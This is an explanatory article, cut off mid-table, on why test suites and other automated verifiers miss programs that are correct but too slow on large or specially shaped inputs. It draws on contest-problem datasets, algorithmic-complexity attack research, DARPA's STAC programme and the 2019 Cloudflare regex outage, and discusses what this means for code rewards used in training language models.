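# Can automated verifiers catch failures that only appear at scale?

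## How a program can pass small tests and fail on large inputs

A scale-dependent failure is a program failure that is absent on small inputs or short runs and appears when the size of the input, the length of the run, the volume of stored data, or the number of machines grows. Most often, the program runs out of time. For example, a program may sort a hundred names correctly in an instant but still be working on a hundred thousand when the user gives up. A program can also run out of memory. In both cases, every answer it returns may be correct, but its use of time or memory grows too quickly, and a tester cannot determine that growth rate from a single small run.

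Programmers check their work automatically, mostly on small inputs, because these are easy to write, quick to run and simple enough for a person to confirm the answer. A *verifier* is any automated procedure that accepts or rejects a program. The most common kind is a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs that a correct program gives. Other verifiers include a language model that reads code and returns a verdict, a stopwatch with a cutoff, and a program that checks mathematical proofs. A verifier's verdict is not guaranteed to be right. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HardTests*, a dataset of programming-contest problems with machine-generated tests, use the term only for rule-based checks, but they also caution that a verifier need not be formal or guarantee correctness.

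Verifiers matter more than they used to because developers now train language models on their scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a program, a verifier gives it a score called the *code reward*, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and exceeding the time limit counts as failing a test. Such a reward reflects speed only if the tests make slow programs exceed the limit. If all the tests are small, a correct program earns 1 whether it is slow or fast, so training does not favour the fast one.

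A verifier can accept a program that is wrong or too slow, which is called a *false acceptance*, or it can reject a good program. Researchers track the first error with *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are good, and the second with *recall*, the share of good programs that the verifier accepts.

Many of the faulty programs that a verifier of contest solutions has to catch are too slow. He et al. collected solutions from three 2024 language models and found that 30.0% of the wrong ones failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of wrong submissions by people. The two groups worked on different sets of problems, so the comparison is rough. He et al. attribute the difference to weaker programmers being more likely to write code that works but is inefficient, which would also make the problem worst for small models early in training.

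### How cost grows with size

A program's *worst-case complexity* is how the largest number of basic steps it takes on any valid input of size n grows with n. Its *average-case complexity* is how the mean number of steps grows. The mean depends on a probability distribution, so someone has to decide which inputs are typical, and a different choice can change the average for the same program. O(n²) means growth no faster than a constant times n², and Θ(n²) means growth at the same rate as n², up to constant factors.

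Suppose two programs look for duplicates in a list of n items. One compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. The other sorts the list first, so that duplicates end up side by side, and takes about n log₂ n steps. The times below are for a machine that performs 10⁸ steps a second.

| Items in the list (n) | n² steps | n log₂ n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 ms | 0.007 ms |
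| 1,000 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 10,000 | 1 s | 1.3 ms |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 17 ms |

At a hundred items, the quadratic program is fifteen times slower, but the difference is unnoticeable because it takes only a tenth of a millisecond, far less than the computer needs to start the program. At a hundred thousand items, it is 6,000 times slower. Suppose the tests have a *resource limit*, a stated amount of time or memory beyond which a run counts as a failure, of two seconds. The quadratic program stays within that limit up to about 14,000 items, so it passes a test suite whose largest input has 10,000 items, which many people would consider large.

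Small tests can even favor the program that is slower on large inputs. If the n log₂ n program does fifty times as much work per step as the quadratic one, perhaps because it is written in a slower language or uses a heavier data structure, it takes 0.33 ms on a hundred items and is slower than the quadratic program. On a hundred thousand items, it takes 0.83 seconds and is 120 times faster.

### When size is not enough

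Some programs that pass small tests can be caught just by using larger ones. He and colleagues describe a contest problem that asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote a program that visits each pair. At full length there are 2 × 10¹⁰ pairs, which would take 200 seconds at the speed assumed above. A faster program needs only one pass through the list, because the answer is half the difference between the square of the sum and the sum of the squares. The slow program passed small tests but failed on random lists of up to the maximum length. Any long list would have exposed the problem, since the number of pairs depends only on the list's length.

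Other slow programs also pass large tests. The first example from He and colleagues uses a rooted tree of n nodes, where every node has one parent except the root at the top, much as folders sit inside folders on a disk. Each node carries a number, and the task is to find, for every node, the total along the path from that node up to the root. The plain program takes the nodes one at a time and follows the path from each to the root, adding as it goes. (A better one starts at the root and works down, reusing each parent's total, so it handles every node once.) The plain program takes at most n times d steps, where d is the depth of the tree, the number of links between the root and the node furthest from it. Whether the program is slow on a large tree therefore depends on d.

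On random trees, d is small. He et al. take it to grow as log n, citing Devroye, Fawzi and Fraiman (2012), *Depth properties of scaled attachment random recursive trees*. Those trees grow one node at a time, and in the simplest version each new node's parent is chosen uniformly at random from the nodes already present. If the nodes are numbered in order of arrival, each step from a late node towards the root lands on a random earlier number. The natural logarithm of the number drops by about 1 per step, so the walk from node n takes about ln n steps. In a tree of 100,000 nodes, a typical node is about twelve links from the root, and the deepest is about thirty. The plain program finishes in roughly a hundredth of a second.

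If the same 100,000 nodes form a single chain, each attached to the one before, the walks have lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99,999. The total is about 5 × 10⁹ steps, so the program needs 50 seconds even though the input is the same size.

The typical depth of a random tree depends on how the test generator builds it. If the generator makes every labelled tree on n nodes equally likely, instead of growing the tree node by node, the typical depth grows as √n (*A random walk among random graphs*, 2024). In *Random trees have height $O(\sqrt{n})$* (2022), Addario-Berry and Donderwinkel prove bounds of this order for several broad families of random trees, and show that the chance of a height above x√n typically falls off like exp(−cx²) for some constant c. At 100,000 nodes, uniformly chosen trees have a typical depth of a few hundred, and the plain program takes a few tenths of a second. That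 is about thirty times longer than on trees grown node by node, but well within a two-second limit. At a million nodes, the program takes about 0.14 seconds on trees grown node by node and around twelve seconds on uniformly chosen ones. Two testers could therefore both report that they had tried large random trees, though one would accept the program and the other would reject it.

Random tests will almost never produce a chain long enough to matter. There are n^(n−2) labelled trees on n nodes, and n!/2 of them are chains. With ten nodes, about one tree in 55 is a chain, so random tests produce one fairly often, but it takes only about 45 steps to process, which is too few to measure. With a hundred nodes, the chance of getting a chain is below one in 10³⁸.

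The same thing happens with plain lists. In another problem that He and colleagues discuss, a player starts on any square in a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and moves right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the most moves the player can make. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a larger model of the same family, wrote a program that plays out the moves from every starting square. When the heights are random, the next square is higher about half the time, so nearly every walk ends quickly and the total work is proportional to the length of the row. The program therefore passed random tests with rows of up to 100,000 squares. It is slow only on rows with a long downhill stretch, which were included only in tests designed to catch slow solutions.

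### Complexity vulnerabilities

Security researchers were studying this gap between typical and worst-case resource use before anyone trained models on code. A *complexity vulnerability* is a flaw that makes a program use far more time or memory on certain valid inputs than on typical inputs of the same size. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that searches for such inputs automatically, and lists sorting, hash tables and regular expressions as places where the flaw arises. The mechanism is different in each, which matters when testing for it.

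Quicksort, a widely used sorting method, picks one element of the list as a pivot, puts the smaller elements on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. If the pivot falls near the middle, each round halves the lists, so the sort takes about log₂ n rounds and on the order of n log n steps. If the pivot is always the smallest element, each round shortens the list by only one. The rounds then handle n elements, n − 1, n − 2 and so on, for a total near n²/2. Sorting 100,000 elements this way takes about 50 seconds, compared with 20 milliseconds on average.

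Which orderings are bad depends on how the program chooses its pivot. In the example Petsios and colleagues use, the pivot is the first element, and the bad ordering is a list that is already sorted. This can happen without an attacker, since people often sort lists that are already in order. With another pivot rule, a sorted list may be harmless, and the bad ordering may be an unusual one instead. Petsios and colleagues give this as a main reason why analysis by hand is laborious, because a small change to the implementation can change which input is the worst case without changing any output.

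Hash tables fail for a related reason. A hash table keeps items in numbered buckets, and a hash function turns each item's key (a word, say) into a number that determines its bucket. When the keys spread evenly, each bucket holds an item or two, and adding n items takes about n steps. Keys that fall into the same bucket collide, and the table keeps them in a list that it must scan for duplicates before adding another. If every key falls into the same bucket, each insertion scans all the earlier keys, and the total is again about n²/2 steps.

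Random keys almost never all land in the same bucket of a hash table. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, put the probability at (1/b)^(n−1) for n keys and b buckets, which is one in 10²⁷ for ten keys and a thousand buckets. But the calculation assumes that the keys are chosen independently of the hash function, and someone who knows the function can choose keys that collide. Crosby and Wallach prepared 90,000 short strings that collide in Perl 5.6.1, and a separate set that collide in Perl 5.8.0, which uses a different hash function. The strings chosen for 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to load in that version and under two seconds in 5.8.0. The strings chosen for 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds in that version and under two seconds in 5.6.1.

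The experiment is well designed because each version of Perl serves as a control for the other. The same strings took nearly two hours in one version and two seconds in the other. Whether an input has an awkward "shape" therefore depends on the program processing it, so a tester cannot build one collection of awkward inputs that works for every program that does the same job.

Results in whole systems were less uniform. Bro, a network monitor, needed 44.5 minutes of processor time for 64,000 colliding packets and 0.86 minutes for as many random ones. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load about 143,000 addresses, a difference that Crosby and Wallach do not consider conclusive. The web server Apache used a quadratic routine to join repeated header fields, and attackers had targeted it. By the time Crosby and Wallach wrote, Apache limited the number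 of fields in a request, to 100 by default, and the routine could no longer do noticeable harm. With 100 fields, a quadratic routine takes 10,000 steps, as in the top row of the table above. A limit on input size can make a bad algorithm safe, and a verifier that ignored the limit would reject a program that never fails in use.

Crosby and Wallach's remedy was to pick the hash function at random when the program starts, from a family in which any two given keys are unlikely to collide. The table can still be slow if the choice is unlucky, but no fixed input is bad every time, provided the choice stays secret.

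Regular expressions are the third case. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and its engine is the program that checks whether a text matches the pattern. Many engines backtrack, which means that where the pattern allows a choice, the engine tries one option and returns to try the next if the rest doesn't match. This can be slow when two neighbouring parts of a pattern can each match anything. The engine can divide n characters between them in about n²/2 ways, and if the match fails, it will have tried them all. If the engine then repeats the attempt from each later position in the text, the work is multiplied by roughly n again.

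Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counts the steps for a pattern of this sort, which matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. A text of three characters takes 23 steps, and one with twenty characters after the equals sign takes 555. Twenty characters with no equals sign, where the match must fail, take 4,067. All of these finish too quickly to notice. If the number of steps on failing texts grows cubically, as the argument above suggests, a text of 2,000 characters, which is not long for a web request, would take a million times as many steps as one of twenty. That is about 4 billion steps, or 40 seconds at 100 million steps per second.

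Some patterns are even slower. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on such slowdowns and of the engines in use, reports that many engines have an exponential worst case. On the machine assumed here, a match that needs 2ⁿ steps for n characters takes more than one second at 27 characters and more than three hours at 40. Half a line of text can therefore be a "large" input, and the tester's difficulty is finding an input with the right shape.

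In 1968, Ken Thompson published a matching method that avoids backtracking by keeping track of every place in the pattern where the match could currently stand and updating all of them for each character. Its running time is proportional to the length of the text. However, *SoK* reports that four major engines have added defences, using three different algorithms, and that these do not always make matching time linear. Other tools look for dangerous patterns by analysing the expression without running it.

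### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

Cloudflare filters traffic between websites and their visitors. On 2 July 2019, one of its engineers merged a new firewall rule meant to recognise attacks that smuggle scripts into web pages. The rule contained a regular expression with the weakness just described. The build system ran the test suite at 13:37 UTC, the tests passed, and deployment began at 13:42. The first alert came three minutes later. The rule was still in trial mode and not yet blocking anything, but it ran on live web requests worldwide and drove the processors handling them to nearly 100% use. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Engineers first suspected an attack, ruled it out, and switched the firewall off everywhere at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09, after a 27-minute outage.

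Graham-Cumming describes a large collection of unit tests, followed by a huge collection of web requests, some of which the firewall should block and some of which it should let through. These tests checked the firewall's answers thoroughly, and no one reports that the new rule gave a wrong one. The suite did not check processor use. A limit on total running time would also have accepted the rule, because Graham-Cumming's colleagues went back to the logs and found that the suite took no longer with the new rule. The test requests, though numerous, did not make the pattern backtrack enough to be noticeable, but ordinary traffic did.

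Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes, and several lie outside testing. Some weeks earlier, a revision meant to reduce the firewall's processor use had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive use. The release procedure also let firewall rules go worldwide in seconds, without the staged release that other Cloudflare software went through. The repairs included manually inspecting all 3,868 rules, profiling the performance of every rule in the test suite, and moving to an engine with guaranteed running time. The new engine is the safest repair because it rules out the bad patterns without anyone having to find them. Profiling each rule is finer than timing the whole suite and might have shown a small rise, but it still depends on which requests the suite contains.

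### Size, shape, cost and limit

A *witness input* is a valid input on which a program gives a wrong answer or exceeds its resource limit. A verifier that works by running programs can reject a slow program only if it runs it on a witness input and recognises the failure. This has four requirements, and these cases include an example of each one not being met.

The verifier has to test inputs large enough to expose the program's inefficiency. The tests for the pair-product problem used inputs that were too small. This is the easiest of the four to fix, as long as the problem states the maximum input size and the tester has enough computing resources to run the test.

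A test input must also have the shape that triggers the failure. Full-sized rows of random heights did not expose the slow program because they contained no long descent, and Cloudflare's requests did not expose the runaway pattern. More computing power helps little, as the arithmetic of the chain shows. The tester needs some idea of how the program works, or a search guided by the program's behaviour. *Performance fuzzing* is a search of this kind that repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps the ones that make the program do the most work. A proof instead covers all inputs of a given size at once, without running the program on any of them.

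In *Understanding and Detecting Real-World Performance Bugs*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2012) examined 109 performance bugs from Apache, Chrome, Mozilla, MySQL and the compiler collection GCC. Exposing 75 of them required inputs with special features, and exposing 71 required large inputs. Nearly half, 52, required both, while only 15 appeared on almost any input. One of the 52 made Firefox hang when a user with twenty open tabs bookmarked them all, because the browser ran a separate database transaction for each tab. Testing the button with two tabs executes every line involved, so testing it with twenty adds nothing to the usual measure of test coverage. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody reported or fixed, which are presumably the hardest to trigger, so the true share that needs both conditions may be higher.

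The verifier also has to measure running time, because comparing outputs doesn't show how long they took to produce. Cloudflare's suite had this gap by design, and it probably helps explain why such bugs survive so long. Jin and colleagues found that performance bugs in Mozilla's software went undiscovered for 935 days on average, compared with 252 days for bugs that produced wrong behaviour.

Finally, the verifier needs a limit to check against. Programming contests state one for each problem, which is one reason research on code rewards relies on them heavily. Most software has no stated limit. Jin and colleagues write that performance testing has a particular difficulty in telling whether a bug has appeared at all. Even bugs that were active on nearly every run were often found only when someone compared the program with a competitor, such as Chrome with Firefox or Safari. Firefox used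 ten times as much processor time as Safari on popular pages such as Gmail, and without that comparison it would not have been obvious that Firefox's figure was too high.

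## Deciding how slow is too slow

A program's running time, unlike its output, has no right answer to check against. Twelve seconds is far too long for a web search and very short for a weather forecast, so someone has to choose the limit.

*HotFuzz* (Blair, Mambretti and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms such a limit can take. It can be a growth rate, so that a program fails if it writes on the order of n³ bytes to disk where n were expected. It can also be a formula, such as 150n seconds for an input of size n, or a rough description, such as "the program hangs for several minutes". The growth rate comes closest to what programmers mean when they complain that something doesn't scale. But a verifier that runs programs gets only a number of seconds or bytes for each input, so it needs another number to compare each result with.

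### One threshold for every program

HotFuzz looks for complexity vulnerabilities in Java code by evolving inputs that make each method run longer. Blair and colleagues ran it on about 400,000 methods. They could not work out a sensible time limit for each one, so they used ten seconds for all of them. If an input keeps a method running that long, the tool records a witness and counts the method as vulnerable.

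The tool then repeats the run in an ordinary Java installation. It keeps the witness only if the program takes more than five seconds and spends that time computing, since a program that is sleeping or waiting for a disk can also look slow. The five-second limit is lower than the search's limit because the search runs Java in a slower mode that gives steadier measurements.

Blair and colleagues expect this rule to raise false alarms, because a delay of a few milliseconds might be a vulnerability in a trading system but harmless in a web service that handles requests in the background. The repeat run does little to remove these false alarms, since it confirms that a method is slow but not that the slowness matters. In Java's standard library and 100 popular add-on libraries, 158 of 167 witnesses passed it. Blair and colleagues leave that judgement to a person, because they consider fewer than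 three hundred cases a reasonable number to read through.

Software companies also disagree about how slow is too slow. One witness made Java's arithmetic for very long numbers take over an hour to add 1 to a number with a huge exponent, because the routine wrote out all the digits before adding. IBM gave the flaw an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Oracle treated it as a lesser "security-in-depth" issue. Google replied that it was not a security vulnerability on Android, where a similar calculation could run for more than 20 hours.

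A fixed threshold also doesn't account for input size. Any method will exceed ten seconds if it gets enough data, and Blair and colleagues note that just reserving space for a list of about a billion items takes Java over a second and 4 GB of memory. They avoid most of these false alarms by starting the search from small values, but the threshold still misses a method that takes nine seconds on a tiny input.

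### A multiple of a trusted program's time

A benchmark can routinely make the kind of comparison that showed Firefox was slower than Safari, if it has a reference solution, which is a trusted program for the same task. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) does this for 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. It times several reference solutions on every test and sets the time limit at three times the longest run of the slowest one. Each language has its own limit, so Python programs are compared with other Python programs. The limits also have to be adapted to the machine that runs the tests.

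How strict the time limit is depends on the size of the tests. Suppose each of the two duplicate-finding programs from the previous section needs 20 milliseconds to start up. If the largest test has 1,000 items, the n log₂ n program finishes in about 20 milliseconds, so the limit is 60 milliseconds. The quadratic program takes 30 and passes. With 100,000 items, the limit rises to about 110 milliseconds, but the quadratic program needs 100 seconds and fails. Nogueira and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for 255 of their problems, and they acknowledge that some edge cases need inputs longer than a model can output. On those problems, the limit may come mostly from start-up time.

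The rule also depends on the slowest reference solution. If one reference solution were quadratic, the limit at 100,000 items would be 300 seconds and every quadratic program would pass. Such solutions are probably rare, because the reference solutions are old contest submissions and Nogueira and colleagues discarded those that the contest sites had labelled incorrect. They also checked the answers and how tangled the code was, but neither check would remove a slow program.

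The limit still serves its purpose, which is to stop endless loops and extremely inefficient programs from holding up the evaluation. Nogueira and colleagues do not score speed because they consider running time unreliable unless the tester has exclusive control of the machine, and they give a similar reason for not setting stricter limits. But a developer who used the benchmark as a code reward would be using a limit not designed to separate efficient programs from inefficient ones.

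### Loose limits and tight limits

A loose time limit lets slow programs through, which lowers precision. A tight one rejects good programs that run on a slow machine or use a slow language, which lowers recall. The size of the test inputs determines how bad this trade-off is.

Suppose a verifier accepts programs in any language, the slowest language needs fifty times as much work per step as the fastest, and the slowest test machine is three times slower than the fastest. The running time of an n log₂ n program can then be up to 150 times the figure in the previous section. The table compares this worst case for a program that should pass with the best case for one that should fail, a quadratic program in the fastest language on the fastest machine. It excludes start-up time.

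| Items in the list | Good program, slowest conditions | Quadratic program, best conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 ms | 10 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| 100,000 | 2.5 s | 100 s |

At 1,000 items no limit works, because any limit that passes the good program also passes the quadratic one. At 10,000 items a limit of half a second separates them, but the two-second limit used earlier is too loose. At 100,000 items the two-second limit rejects the good program, but any limit from three seconds to ninety would work. So a tester who can run large inputs of the right shape doesn't need to choose the limit precisely.

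This stops working when the good and bad growth rates are close. If the best method takes n steps and the one to be rejected takes n log₂ n, the ratio between them is 17 at 100,000 items and only 30 at a billion. A factor of 150 from languages and machines is much larger than that ratio at any size anyone could test. Separate limits for each language, as in PROBE, remove most of that factor, and identical machines remove more. Two competent programmers' code can still easily differ by a factor of two or three.

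If training used a single time limit for all languages, the same efficient algorithm could earn a reward of 0 in Python and 1 in C++. The reward would then favour switching languages over finding a better algorithm.

### Fixing the machine, the limit and the input

The most thorough attempt to remove these ambiguities was *Space Time Analysis for Cybersecurity* (STAC), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in April 2015 and was planned to last 48 months. Research teams built tools for analysing programs, and challenge teams wrote programs with planted flaws to test them. A control team analysed the same programs with existing techniques to provide a baseline. The analyses took place in a series of timed exercises called engagements.

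Raytheon BBN Technologies and CyberPoint International wrote the challenges. BBN's *Developing Algorithms That Leak or Explode in Complexity (DALEC)* (2019) describes them as a way to diagnose how the research tools behaved as well as measure how they performed. CyberPoint's final report, *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019), covers 16 Java applications and more than 50 flaws. Some leaked secrets through the timing or size of messages, and the rest were complexity vulnerabilities.

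Each question about a complexity vulnerability named a resource (time, memory or disk space) and a limit on it. It also set an input budget (the number of bytes an attacker could send) and the probability with which the attack had to succeed. Everyone measured on the same model of small Intel computer with 16 GB of memory. The program was vulnerable if some input within the budget could push it past the limit on that machine with the required probability. Some questions asked about flaws that weren't there, so a team could not score well by always answering yes.

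Unlike HotFuzz's threshold, the input budget takes the size of the input into account. Anyone can exhaust a server by sending it enough data, so a limit on time or memory alone would classify every server as vulnerable. With a budget, a server counts as vulnerable only if a small input can do disproportionate damage.

Even with all this fixed, the verdicts were less stable than the definition suggests. CyberPoint had built one flaw around a slow number routine in Java 7. The routine was faster in Java 8, so the flaw disappeared when the programme switched versions, and CyberPoint wrote its own slow routine to restore it. An attack on a memory flaw in a game called BattleBoats exceeded the memory limit only 80% of the time, because the result depended on when Java cleared unused data. A tester who ran the attack once therefore had a one-in-five chance of missing the flaw.

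CyberPoint also changed whose requests it timed. In the first engagements, it proved a time flaw by showing that the attacker's own request took too long. Later it ran an ordinary user's requests during and after the attack and checked whether any missed the time limit. The later test is closer to what matters in practice, because a server that spends an hour on one request may still be serving everyone else normally.

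Budgets were hard to set as well. In one question about a voting program, CyberPoint International intended the answer to be that the attack would not fit in the budget of 4,000 bytes. By its count, the attack needed 4,542 bytes, with 462 to log in and 510 for each of eight registration keys. The teams got under the budget by keeping one encrypted connection open instead of negotiating a new one for each key. CyberPoint had written the program and still misjudged it, because it had counted the bytes only for the attack it knew about. Showing that a program is safe within a budget requires ruling out every attack that fits, including those nobody has thought of.

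#### How the teams did

CyberPoint describes many of the results flaw by flaw, and they are mixed. In Engagement 7, the last, all seven teams found that a game called Suspicion could be made to fill the disk, and all seven correctly found that a repaired version could not. CyberPoint had rebuilt this flaw from one that no team found in Engagements 3 and 4. The later success does not clearly show progress, because the teams triggered the flaw by sending a negative count, which was easier than using the arithmetic overflow that CyberPoint had planted.

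The research tools' advantage over existing ones is also uncertain. CyberPoint set aside two questions in Engagement 7 that the control team lost by misreading the wording. On CyberPoint's other questions, including some about leaked secrets, the research teams did better on one, and the control team got two right that the research teams, working together, got wrong. The research teams had a clearer lead on BBN's questions. Differences of one or two questions are too small to rank the teams, and CyberPoint thought the two sides were more closely matched than the engagement's results suggested.

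Unplanned flaws made the scores even harder to interpret. A team needed to find only one flaw per question, and many programs contained easier ones that CyberPoint had not intended. CyberPoint ran simple fuzzers every night to catch these before the engagements, but the fuzzers missed many.

Blair and colleagues later ran HotFuzz on the STAC programs, and it flagged 5 of the 36 that were vulnerable to complexity attacks. They counted a success when a method HotFuzz flagged also ran during the known attack. The uniform ten-second threshold is one possible reason for the low figure. Others are that HotFuzz could call only a minority of the methods and that it measured running time, whereas some of STAC's flaws consumed memory or disk space.

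### Leaving resource use out of the score

Most programs come with no budget, reference machine or stated limit. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AutoBaxBuilder*, which automates the writing of security tests. It builds on BaxBench, a benchmark in which language models write the server side of small web applications. Ordinary tests check that each application works, and then scripted attacks, called exploits, check whether it is secure. AutoBaxBuilder uses language models to write both the tests and the exploits.

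Von Arx and colleagues tested for CWE-400, "uncontrolled resource consumption", an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, but left it out of their main security scores because detecting it meant detecting excessive memory use, and it was unclear how much was excessive. The exploits often relied on how an application handled large volumes of data, which its description did not specify. Many web frameworks also offer no defence against heavy request loads, so a model using one could not have written a program that passed. The problem affected BaxBench's expert-written exploits as well as the generated ones.

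Four reviewers, three of them co-authors, examined a sample of 12 applications. They rated 97% of the exploits sound overall, but every CWE-400 report was judged unsound by at least one of them. Although one objection out of four is a low threshold, the CWE-400 reports clearly fared worse than those in other categories.

AutoBaxBuilder guards against bad exploits by keeping an exploit only if it flags a vulnerable program and clears a repaired version of it. This check cannot correct an arbitrary cutoff. If the cutoff is 100 MB, a program that uses 150 MB fails and a version trimmed to 50 MB passes, so the exploit is kept even if 150 MB would never have caused trouble.

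Von Arx and colleagues also calculated the scores with CWE-400 included, which lowered the security scores slightly but didn't change the overall trend. The effect varied greatly between applications. The table gives the share of working programs that passed each kind of exploit in four of the BaxBench applications.

| Application | Working programs | Passed the other security exploits | Passed the CWE-400 exploit |
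|---|---|---|---|
| ClickCount | 154 | 96.8% | 16.2% |
| ZipToTxt | 40 | 100% | 2.5% |
| Forum | 185 | 55.7% | 94.6% |
| Logger | 202 | 4.5% | 11.9% |

Including CWE-400 cuts the share of ClickCount programs rated secure from 97% to at most 16%. It makes little difference for Logger, because nearly all the programs fail anyway. The overall trend can therefore stay stable even when the verdict on particular programs reverses completely.

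Some of the 39 programs that failed in ZipToTxt may well have had a real flaw, so the figures do not show which alarms were false. ZipToTxt accepts compressed files, and a small file that expands to an enormous size is a well-known attack. CyberPoint planted a vulnerability of this kind in STAC, and two research teams found it.

Dropping the category let von Arx and colleagues avoid penalising good programs for failing an arbitrary test, but it also meant accepting any program whose only fault is that it exhausts the server's memory. They suggest that their pipeline could one day supply rewards for training models to write secure code. Without CWE-400, those rewards would not train a model to limit memory use. If each task description stated the available memory and the largest permitted request, the exploits could test programs against definite limits, although this would not help where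 the framework has no defence.

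## Fixed test suites used as rewards

The usual code reward is modeled on how programming contest sites judge submissions. A contest sets a resource limit, a maximum input size, and a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct.

The developer stores a list of tests for each problem. The model reads the problem and writes a program. A sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, runs the program on each stored input, stops it if it exceeds the limit, and compares its output with the expected one. Since the reward is 1 only if every test passes and 0 otherwise, He and colleagues stop testing at the first failure. Their problems have 39 tests on average, and checking a program takes 5.1 seconds on one processor, which they consider negligible compared with running and updating the model. In *CodeContests+*, by contrast, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe checking as a bottleneck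 in training. They built a cluster of 25,000 processor cores for it and give each program two cores to itself, so that other work on the machine doesn't affect its running time.

In the method that Wang and colleagues use, the model writes a group of programs for the same problem. Each program's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. (They use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the scores are the same either way.) Suppose a group of sixteen contains four programs that are correct and fast, four that are correct but slow, and eight that are wrong. If all the tests are small, the fast and slow programs all pass and score +1. If one test is large enough to make the slow programs fail, the fast ones score +1.73 and the slow ones −0.58, so training discourages the slow method instead of encouraging it.

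### Slow programs in CodeContests

Contest sites rarely publish their full tests. Codeforces, one of the largest, shows tests after a contest but cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. Even a list of 100,000 single-digit numbers takes about 200,000 characters, so a developer who copies the visible tests gets only the small ones.

Li, Choi and colleagues faced this problem when they built CodeContests, a dataset of about 13,600 coding problems described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). They made extra tests by mutating existing inputs: flipping bits, raising or lowering whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters. They kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems with too few tests from the evaluation sets.

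To see which failures the tests still missed, they manually examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved. They did the same for APPS, an earlier dataset.

| Test suite | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, copied tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
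| CodeContests, after mutation and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

In a sample of 50 programs that pass CodeContests, 21 (42%) are correct but too slow. He and colleagues report this share as 46%, but their figure mistakenly includes the incorrect programs. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, but even 29% would be a serious problem for a reward.

Li and colleagues enforced the contests' time and memory limits, so the slow programs passed because the inputs were not demanding enough. Mutation does little to fix this, because none of the edits makes an input much longer, and a mutated copy of a small test is usually another small test. Among the programs with right answers, 13 of 19 were too slow before the extra tests and 21 of 48 were too slow afterwards. The two samples cover different problems and are too small to show whether mutation helped.

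The figures may overstate how often an ordinary incorrect program passes the tests, because the model had up to a million attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, even a rare kind of incorrect program can pass. Reinforcement learning also makes many attempts and reinforces the ones that pass, so it can reinforce these rare programs too.

Randomly mutating a test input can also make it invalid, for example by adding a cycle to a graph that should have none. Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million of the generated tests in CodeContests against the problems' stated rules, and only 67.1% were valid. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the test suite rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They attribute this to invalid tests and to the lack of proper answer checking for problems with several right answers. A model training on such a problem gets almost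 no reward, even when its programs are correct.

### Why model-written tests stay small

TACO, a dataset of about 26,000 problems, uses test inputs that a language model wrote out directly. A model can read a problem's rules, so it seems a better source of tests than random edits. But it can write only a limited amount of text at once, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can't write out a graph with a million vertices.

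The inputs get smaller still if the model must also write the expected output. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write complete tests, with inputs and outputs, for a large collection of coding questions. When He and colleagues reproduced the method, they had one model write 20 tests per problem and a second model write a solution. They treated any test the solution failed as wrong and removed it.

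To state the output for a long input, the model has to work through the whole computation in text. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip on each number, it would get the output right 99.5% of the time for five numbers, but less than 1% of the time for 5,000. The model therefore tends to write small tests whose answers it can get right, and the filter removes many of the longer ones it does attempt.

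In one problem that He and colleagues tried, a cafeteria has N main dishes and M side dishes but doesn't offer some pairs, and the task is to find the most expensive meal it does offer. After filtering, 16 tests remained, none with more than five main dishes or five side dishes. A program that tries every pair passed these tests, the largest of which takes it 25 steps. With 100,000 dishes of each kind, which the problem allows, the program would take 10 billion steps, or 100 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

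He et al. propose a way around the difficulty for problems without a reference solution. A model writes a simple, slow program to produce trustworthy expected outputs for ten small inputs. It also writes a short generator program that produces one input of the maximum size, which in the cafeteria problem means 100,000 dishes of each kind. This large test has no expected output, and a program passes it by finishing in time. On 165 problems with 50 solutions each, these tests accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for the AceCoder method, and rejected slightly fewer correct ones.

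Small tests can still be a useful reward when speed hardly matters. Zeng and colleagues report that training on their tests improved a model's score on the HumanEval-plus benchmark by over 25% in 80 steps. Most problems in the original HumanEval have no time constraint, so the gain is little evidence of whether the model learned to write programs that scale.

### Programs that write the tests

HardTests applies the same idea to problems that do have reference solutions. It uses GPT-4o to make up to four kinds of input. The model mostly writes generator programs rather than the inputs themselves, because a few lines of code can produce a list of 100,000 numbers.

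| Kind of input | How the pipeline makes it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The model writes it directly, in at most 300 characters | 10 |
| Random | A generator draws random values from the allowed range | 20 |
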